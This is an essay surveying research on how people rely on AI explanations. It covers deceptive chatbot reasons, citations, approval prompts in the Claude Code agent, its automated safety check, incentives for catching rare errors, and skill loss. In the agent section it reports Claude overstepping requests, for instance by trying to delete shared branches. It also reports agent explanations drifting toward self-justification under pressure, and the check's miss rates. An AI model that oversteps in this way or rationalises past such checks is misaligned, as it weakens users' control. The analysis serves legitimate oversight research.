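Readers can check a bare label against what they already know about the subject, but an explanation adds new claims, which are hard to judge from memory. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot defending the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It says that two processes, lyophilization and chromatography, emit carbon monoxide and worsen the climate crisis. Manufacturers do use both processes to make vaccines, but there is no evidence that either produces significant greenhouse gas emissions. The chatbot's claims would support the headline if they were true, and most readers don't know enough to spot the mistake without looking it up.

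This could explain why a false label with a reason moves belief more than a false label alone, but the experiment did not test it directly. The trivia results don't fit this explanation well, because readers could not have checked those reasons from memory either, yet the reasons made no significant difference. Perhaps people had such weak opinions about the trivia that the label, which raised belief in false statements to 3.48 by itself, had already caused most of the change in belief.

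Readers can spot some flaws in an explanation without outside knowledge. A reason is *logically invalid* if it could be true and the verdict still be wrong. For example, a headline might claim that vaccine factories are the leading cause of climate change. The reason "vaccine factories use a lot of electricity" is invalid because it doesn't establish that claim, even if it is true. The reason "vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than anything else" is false but logically valid, because the headline would follow from it.

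Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive reason was invalid. The difference may be larger, because the group with valid reasons seems to include people who saw only a label. They describe a comparison among people who saw reasons, but their table counts all 11,780 judgements. If about half of the deceptive reasons were invalid, the published averages imply that belief in false headlines was about 2.9 after a valid reason and 2.35 after an invalid one. An invalid reason would then have been no more persuasive than the wrong label alone, contrary to the popular reading of the photocopier experiment.

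Invalid reasons for doubting true headlines persuaded people about as well as valid ones. It may be easier to make people doubt a headline than believe one.

### Reasoning ability and prior knowledge

Reasoning skill did not noticeably protect people from deceptive explanations. Participants answered three questions from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shaw and Nave also used. After reading a deceptive explanation, people who scored one standard deviation above average believed false headlines only about 0.05 points less than average scorers did. Three questions are a crude measure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the result makes sense if the problem is that readers lack facts, since they can't work out how much carbon monoxide a vaccine factory emits by reasoning alone.

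People also rated their own knowledge of each topic. In the full model, after reading a deceptive reason, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines about 0.05 points less than average and true headlines about 0.2 points more. Their knowledge seems to have helped a little with true headlines and hardly at all with false ones. This does not support Danry and colleagues' suggestion that people who thought they knew more might be *more* likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive reason. A test of what people actually knew might have given a different result.

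GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked to newer models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the models to argue either for or against the theory. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People also rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative. Because the study tested whole conversations, it does not show how much the AI's reasons added to the effect of its stated opinion.

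### Sources and contradictions

If people accept false reasons because they cannot check them, giving them sources might help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from an AI called Theta, whose answers were prepared in advance so that half were correct. Each of Theta's answers came with a reason, links to three sources, both, or neither.

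| Share who agreed with the AI | Neither | Reason only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Reasons alone increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 points but reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

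Reasons also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask one if Theta gave no reason for it, compared with 28% if it did.

Whether to show reasons along with the sources depends on how accurate the AI is. People caught more of the AI's errors when they saw only sources (31.8% against 23.1%), but accepted more of its right answers when they saw both sources and reasons. On these figures, showing both leads to more correct final answers if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots are more accurate than that on factual questions, so a company that measures only the accuracy of final answers would add the reasons, and its users would miss more of the AI's errors.

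Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain the difference. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a source still agreed with the wrong answer, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

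Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Readers can find a contradiction, like an invalid argument, without checking other sources. The people who accepted the contradictory answers either missed the contradiction or ignored it. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the questions could account for some of the difference.

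Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues had watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. When sources were available, these people opened them 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Having a researcher watch probably made them more careful than they would be at home.

### Evidence on the same page

Opening a link takes time and attention, so people might check the evidence more often if it were on the same page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model predicted whether each claim was true and gave its certainty as a percentage. Its predictions were correct for half of the claims. Participants could click to reveal the two documents behind each prediction without leaving the page, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the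 prediction or do more research.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly predicted that the claim was false. According to its explanation, the claim distorted a quotation. The full quotation was reported to be that a badly placed windmill might never repay the energy used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Participants could open the document and read the quotation.

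One group saw explanations like this, which gave reasons for the verdict. A second saw explanations of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right predictions | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong predictions | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Said they used the explanation | 61% | 59% | 34% |
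| Said they used the evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Across all three groups, people used the AI's prediction in 55% of decisions. They said they relied on the evidence in 68% of decisions and on the explanation in 52%. The 34% in the last group refers to a sentence that only restated the verdict. Only three of the 208 people never opened a document. Participants checked far more than Kim and colleagues saw online, probably because they could reach the evidence in one click. The setting may also have mattered, since their job was to check facts and they had little else to do.

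Reasons made people less likely to read all the evidence, but they did not significantly change how often people used wrong predictions. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That is plausible, particularly because these explanations quoted the documents and were easy to compare with them. But everyone had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. People could also choose "do more research" without finding the error or giving a different answer. The 36% who used a wrong prediction are therefore not comparable with the 68% to 83% who agreed with Theta's wrong answers.

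The most useful evidence for our emergency doctor might be last year's X-ray beside today's. If the same pale patch appears in both, it is probably an old scar, and the doctor can see this faster than they could read a paragraph about pneumonia.

### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not understand the evidence for an AI's answers. High school graduates judged the AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI was right half the time. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted 61% of right answers and about 53% of wrong ones. When they also saw an argument for the answer, they accepted 75% of right answers and about 58% of wrong ones. When they saw arguments both for and against it, they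 accepted 68% of right answers and about 47% of wrong ones.

Two-sided arguments were thus the only kind of explanation that clearly made people less likely to accept wrong answers, which supports the suggestion that the screeners at MIT Solve should see both sides. However, people who read the AI's full chain of thought judged just as accurately as those who saw two-sided arguments (60.4% in both groups), which contradicts Palod and colleagues' claim that only two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong. Both groups were more accurate than people who saw only the answer (53.8%), but with only 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

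### Sources in everyday use

The sources in these experiments were better than the ones people often get. *When Should I Trust This?* notes that chatbots can misrepresent a source or invent one, and that links can make an answer look reliable even when readers don't open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to 4,927 American adults. Links increased people's trust in the results, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The study did not measure whether people relied on the results.

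Experts may also rely on a citation instead of checking. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns of this after an experiment in which physicians saw AI advice with citations. But none of them saw the advice without citations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the advice.

Many everyday chatbot answers contain no link that people could use to check them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Among answers that people could have checked or disputed, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links. People questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies. People who did not may have believed the answer or looked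 it up elsewhere, which the records would not show. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" also counted as checking, although it only asks the system that made the claim.

A single session of judging headlines also differs from regular use because Kim and colleagues never told participants which of Theta's answers were right. A regular user has time to discover what an AI gets wrong, or to stop checking its answers. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they discussed real and fake news items with a chatbot. People were 21% more accurate with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so false reasons probably didn't cause the decline. But the study had no comparison group without the chatbot,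 and each unaided test had only a few new items, so boredom or chance could explain some of the decline.

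## Approval prompts in a coding agent

People who use an AI at work may judge its proposals dozens or hundreds of times a day, compared with 15 or 20 times in a typical experiment. Some of the best evidence on such frequent review comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming *agent* (a language model that carries out a task instead of only advising on it). A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and Claude edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer to make it.

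Until August 2026, Claude Code normally started in Manual mode. In this mode, the software stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and the developer approves or rejects each one, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Claude also writes a short description of a command. In an example from Anthropic's *Hooks guide*, the description for "ls" is "Lists files and directories". This explanation is thin because it covers what the command does but not why Claude needs it or what could go wrong.

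Most commercial agents' approval prompts show little more than a one-line command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even an expert may learn little from such a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py. To judge the command, the developer has to open and read the file, which takes much more effort than clicking "yes".

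An accurate description could mislead a developer too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code). Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A description such as "Delete old branches" would have been true and would have matched the request, so a busy developer could easily have approved it. Agents' explanations may also get worse when a task is hard to finish within the rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* reports that the explanations then shift towards justifying the agent's actions, while remaining fluent and plausible.

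### Fewer prompts with experience

Developers can also let Claude act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how often they did this. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

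Anthropic took this as a sign of growing trust, but noted that manual approval was the default, so some people may simply have taken time to change their settings. People who were uneasy about the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have watched its work more closely, but some of the extra interruptions probably replaced rejections, because a developer who has turned off approval prompts can no longer stop Claude by rejecting a command and has to interrupt it instead.

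Users were approving 93% of prompts when Anthropic first described its automated alternative to them. By August 2026, they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then, 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

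Anthropic concludes that many people approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of proposed commands if three in every hundred were bad. Data on which commands people rejected would be more informative.

Developers vary in how carefully they say they review permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 developers and other software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

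### One dangerous command per session

To find out how many bad commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving it had no effect. Anthropic also tested its automated check, a second AI model that reviews what Claude is about to do, on the same commands.

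| 1,053 dangerous commands | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the automated check stopped 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped barely more than using the check alone. A person who reviews what a good automated check lets through may therefore add very little.

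Testers also became less vigilant as they worked. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's results stayed the same. Some of this difference could be because people who clicked through without reading would have reached 50 prompts fastest. But tiredness and habit cannot be the main reason testers did so badly, because they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

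A more likely reason is that the testers had little to lose, since the code was not theirs. A developer whose own project is at risk has a much stronger reason to read each command. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made the testers more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it designed the study and sells the product. It says that among its business customers, developers who use the automated check submit about 25% more finished changes. If the researchers chose the kinds of command that the check was built to block, the 89% may overstate how well it works. The study also gives no figures for false alarms, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053.

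In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

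Data from real use also seem to support the automated check, though less decisively. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, developers chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises.

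### People who caught more

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second relied on an automated review, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

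The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than human approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The published counts imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, automated review about 54% and the standing rules about 40%. People therefore did no worse than automated review, and they stopped a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did.

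The frequency of errors probably explains much of the gap. In Yan's experiment, nearly two in five actions were overreach, so checking would often reveal a problem. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants also had only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language instead of showing a technical command. Any of these differences could have helped Yan's participants, but comparing the two studies cannot show which ones did.

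Neither study isolates the effect of explanations. Anthropic did not compare prompts with and without Claude's description, and does not report what description, if any, came with the dangerous command. A description might have alerted testers to the danger or falsely reassured them. Researchers could measure the effect of a description by showing half the testers the command alone and the other half the command with a description, then comparing how many in each group reject it.

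Anthropic, however, kept explanations away from its automated check. The check reads the user's messages and the commands, but not Claude's messages or its descriptions of the commands. Anthropic writes that a rationalisation from Claude, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", might otherwise lead the check to a bad decision. When Anthropic included Claude's messages and the output of the tools it had used, the check did worse on the 52 real cases. Anthropic added both at once, so the result does not show that the explanations caused the drop. But if an AI reviewer needs protection from persuasive text, it is odd that a human reviewer has to read it.

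### The new default

Anthropic first offered the automated check, which it calls *auto mode*, as an optional preview, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers still started in Manual mode in September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic also began making it the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans in late October.

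Developers can switch back to Manual mode, and those who had chosen a different default kept it. In auto mode, Claude Code lets Claude read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other actions to the check. If the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the developer for approval.

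Developers who approved every command unread lost very little from this change. They could reject any command, but they would not have noticed a wrong one, so they did not have decision control. Developers who read every command do lose control if they accept the new default. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for them and recommends that they keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

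### Approving a plan

A more hopeful reading is that developers have moved their attention from single commands to whole plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude studies the code and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the developer approves it. Users rejected 39% of these plans in Anthropic's August figures, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action.

Developers might judge plans more carefully because they can compare a plan with what they wanted, which they know better than anyone. They also review a plan only once for a long stretch of work, and a bad plan could waste all of it. In the formula for when people check, each check of a plan therefore offers a larger gain.

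The gap between 39% and 3% still exaggerates how much more critical people are of plans. To turn a plan down, the developer chooses "No, keep planning" and says what to change. Someone who likes a plan but wants an extra test would also choose this option, and two such requests before approval would count as rejecting two plans out of three. Asking for a change is some evidence that the developer read what they were shown, which approving a command is not, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

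Even a developer who reads a plan carefully can't catch some errors. "Remove old branches" could be a sensible step, and only the later command would show that Claude was about to delete the shared copies. The approval menu's first option is usually "Yes, and use auto mode", so a developer who picks it may never see that command. They then depend on the automated check, on watching and interrupting the agent themselves, and on reviewing the finished work. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% of developers said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. A final review works well for edits that a developer can undo, but it comes too late to prevent a permanent deletion.

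People who want to decide may still decide badly. In Yan's experiment, people who could set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. People could approve flawed plans in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to hide serious flaws in plans, as Anthropic hid dangerous commands among the prompts, and count how many people notice.

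The evidence that developers lost control over single steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gained control over plans. Much of the loss came before the default changed, when developers still saw a prompt for every command but had largely stopped using the prompts to judge the commands.

### Paying people to catch rare errors

An employer might try to keep people alert by paying them for accurate work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call the problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*, as Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put the argument in a more general mathematical form. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker catches its errors with probability q, then

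**accuracy of the finished work = 1 − p × (1 − q)**

Suppose the AI is wrong once in a thousand tasks. A worker who copies every answer is right 99.9% of the time, and one who catches 90% of the errors is right 99.99% of the time. If the employer pays for right answers, the careful worker earns almost nothing extra for checking.

The employer can make checking worthwhile for the worker only by paying much more for each right answer. In the following example, a check again finds 90% of errors, and the worker dislikes doing it as much as losing 5 cents.

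| Invented figures, 1,000 tasks | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay needed per right answer | $0.28 | $1.11 | $55.56 |
| Errors caught, on average | 180 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Total pay | $272 | $1,106 | $55,550 |

Checking all 1,000 tasks takes only $50 worth of effort in each column. The cost rises because the employer cannot see who is checking and has to reward right answers instead, and the AI would have produced nearly all of those anyway. Unless a single error would be extremely expensive, a sensible employer will stop paying for checking long before the last column.

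Yin and colleagues proved that more elaborate payment schemes, such as checking a random sample of the work or paying a large bonus for very high scores, do not remove the problem. As long as pay depends only on accuracy, it has to grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, though it might grow more slowly. This is because the records of careful and careless workers become almost identical.

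Their solution is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how good the AI is. If 2% of the tasks in the example contained planted errors, a bonus of about $2.78 per correction would be enough. Over 1,000 tasks, the worker would catch about 18 of the 20 planted errors and earn about $50 in bonuses, enough to make up for the effort of checking.

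Planting errors works only if workers cannot tell them from real ones, and if nobody acts on a planted error that workers miss. Anthropic's study met the second condition because the dangerous commands were only text on a screen. A hospital that planted wrong diagnoses would have to correct each one before the emergency doctor treated the patient.

The theory also assumes that people weigh only pay against effort, but many developers care about their code, and many doctors would check a diagnosis without a bonus. Bastani and Cachon reply that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test it, since they did not compare different rewards or error rates.

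According to Wharton's article, organisations could respond by delaying the use of a better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable one that keeps people alert. A more attractive option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which of its outputs to check. If the emergency doctor knew that the software was excellent at spotting broken ribs but often mistook heart failure for pneumonia, the doctor could accept its reports on ribs and spend the time saved on patients with a cough and swollen ankles.

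## Skill and deference after months of AI use

Bonuses and planted errors can make people want to check an AI's work, but they also need the skill to recognise a mistake. In the formula for when people check, this skill is *d*, the chance that a check would find the error. If months of AI use weaken this skill, people may also become less willing to disagree with the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong 15% of the time, a right answer is worth 50 cents and a check takes 5 cents' worth of effort. Someone who finds 90% of errors can expect to gain 6.75 cents from a check, so they make it. If they get out of practice and find only 60%, the expected gain falls to 4.5 cents, so they stop checking and get even less practice.

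Explanations might prevent this if people learned from them. Our emergency doctor could become better at diagnosis by reading a sound reason with every X-ray, or could read only the diagnosis and learn nothing. Most studies of such learning last a single session and end by testing people without the AI. The few longer studies mostly use AI systems that give no reasons, or do not measure the effect of the reasons separately.

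### Learning from an AI's reasons

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In one, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. In another, they chose first and saw both afterwards. People made better decisions with this help but did not learn from it, even though the explanations contained useful facts. In the last, people saw only an explanation and had to work out the answer from it, and they both made better decisions and learned.

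People who are given the answer can ignore the facts behind it, which is probably why removing the recommendation helped. But few hospitals would buy diagnostic software that didn't show its diagnosis, so Gajos and others looked for a way to keep the recommendation and still teach people something. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that most explanations only justify the AI's answer, while a person who had a different answer in mind wants to know why that answer was wrong.

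In one experiment, 628 American adults chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed the advantages of pilates, including that people usually do it in groups and can do it indoors, as Natalie preferred. In a *contrastive* explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. The researchers predicted this choice with a simple model based on other people's unaided answers.

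Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI, then another five alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. One group never had the AI, and two groups saw other versions of the contrast. The scores below are adjusted for performance on the first five questions.

| Type of help | Right afterwards, without AI | Matched the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
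| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown after they chose | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the likely choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the contrast with the likely choice learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, although the difference of 8 points is less than half a question out of five. It is less clear that predicting people's mistakes helped, because the somewhat worse results from the contrast with a random exercise could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

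The comparisons with the group that had no AI are a little less fair, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20%, apparently only from the groups that had an AI. This would make those groups look better, but it does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

Learning more did not make people better at rejecting the AI's errors, at least during the same session. When the AI was wrong, people using it were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without it. The last column of the table overstates how much the AI misled people, because the researchers had it suggest the mistake that people were most likely to make anyway. This is also a demanding test of contrastive explanations, which work by correcting a common mistake but in these cases supported one.

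People also judged their own learning poorly. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they improved, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

An AI can give a right answer with a reason that could mislead anyone who tried to learn from it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, tested this with 160 Americans, who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After reading a short description of each style, participants classified six photographs alone, twelve with one of four kinds of help, and six more alone.

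The AI's answers were always right. GPT-4o wrote explanations that matched them for one group and mismatched explanations for another, such as a description of an Art Nouveau building in terms that apply to Art Deco. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

| | Right with help | Right afterwards, alone | Mark for descriptions |
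|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with right reasons | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with wrong reasons | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues found that people who had seen wrong explanations from an AI later did 12 points better on the task alone than people who had never had an AI, so on balance the help had taught them something. They did about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers. They scored 9 points lower than people who had seen right explanations, or about half a photograph out of six, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.085). The researchers conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but their results support a milder conclusion.

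Once the AI was gone, this group's accuracy fell by 22.7 points. The researchers point out that this was the largest drop, but it was only slightly more than the 22.5 points among people who had seen only the answers. Accuracy also fell by 9.6 points in the group that never had an AI, so the last six photographs were probably harder or people were getting tired.

The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong reasons described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046). The people shown wrong reasons could have learned to recognise the buildings from twelve correctly labelled examples while picking up false ideas about what made them Art Deco or Georgian. Those ideas might do little harm until someone has to judge an unusual building or explain the difference between the styles to a colleague.

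To teach someone a subject, an explanation has to be true of that subject, whether or not it faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. The language model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would still teach a child to add correctly. By contrast, if software diagnosed pneumonia from the marker that a portable X-ray machine leaves on the image, a faithful explanation would teach a doctor something useful about the software but nothing about pneumonia.

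### Asking for help too often

People can also fail to learn because the AI does the work for them. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, found that people who asked an AI for help early and often did worse once they no longer had it. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it tested how people learn a new skill and cannot show what happens to an existing skill over months.

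The 132 participants solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could ask an AI for help, then alone for another eight. On request, the AI revealed the correct position of either one object or three, depending on the group, without giving reasons. Each request took a fifth of a point off the score for a solved puzzle.

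The researchers compared 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, with people who had started at a similar level and never asked. In the last phase, the heavy users put 4.15 of the six objects in the right place and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for the others. Light users did about as well as similar people who had not used the AI.

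People chose how often to ask the AI, so this result does not prove that relying on it stunted their skills. Someone who was tired or struggling with the puzzles would have asked more often and done worse later even if the AI had no effect. Matching people on their first eight minutes only partly corrects for this. The comparison group also seems to include people who had the AI but never used it, and they may have been unusually determined or confident.

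Wu and colleagues randomly assigned access to the AI, so it is fairer to compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not. On average, people who could reveal three objects did no worse afterwards than people without an AI. People who could reveal only one did somewhat worse (p = 0.08), perhaps because the hints interrupted their thinking without making the puzzle much easier.

The average for the more helpful AI may hide a difference between people who started out weaker and those who started out stronger. Among the weaker starters, those with this AI later placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for those without it. Among the stronger starters, the figures were 5.19 and 4.82. The weaker group asked for help more often but was slightly more likely to report having found a strategy. These groups had only about 20 people each, and the researchers do not report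 directly testing whether the AI widened the gap.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, and the advantage remained a week later. Part of the benefit came from spending less time writing and more time looking for information. These students could use their AI to find information, whereas the puzzle AI could only give part of the answer.

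### Colonoscopies without the AI

A study of colonoscopies offers some of the most direct evidence that AI might erode the skills of experienced professionals. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find adenomas. Doctors there then used the AI in some colonoscopies but not in others.

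In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the skill.

The AI marks suspicious spots on the video without giving reasons, so the study provides evidence about skill but not about explanations. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark may search the rest of the screen less thoroughly, whereas reading a reason at least requires some thought about the case. It is unknown whether reading reasons would protect a doctor's skill over months. In *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) asks whether clinicians who routinely review an AI's diagnoses still develop the reasoning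 they would need without it.

The fall in Poland has other possible explanations. The three-month periods were not assigned at random, and the patients may have differed. The doctors were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI. Most importantly, even with AI they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. If the AI works as intended, something besides lost skill probably lowered the detection rate, such as a heavier workload or healthier patients. Lost skill could still account for part of the fall.

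Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Rinta-Kahila and others on a longer-running case in accounting, where a company's staff had used software for years to manage fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. People found out how far their skills had declined only when the company stopped using the software. This was conventional automation, but a hospital could miss a decline in its doctors' skills in the same way if they always worked with AI. It could check by having doctors read some cases without the AI and comparing their results from year to year, which would also give them practice.

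Losing a skill may not matter if people can still notice the technology's mistakes without it. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but drivers with satellite navigation hardly need to, and they can see if it is directing them into a river. However, a doctor who has lost the ability to spot adenomas cannot catch one that the AI missed, and so has lost some control over the decision even if the AI is available every day.

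### Deference in conversations with Claude

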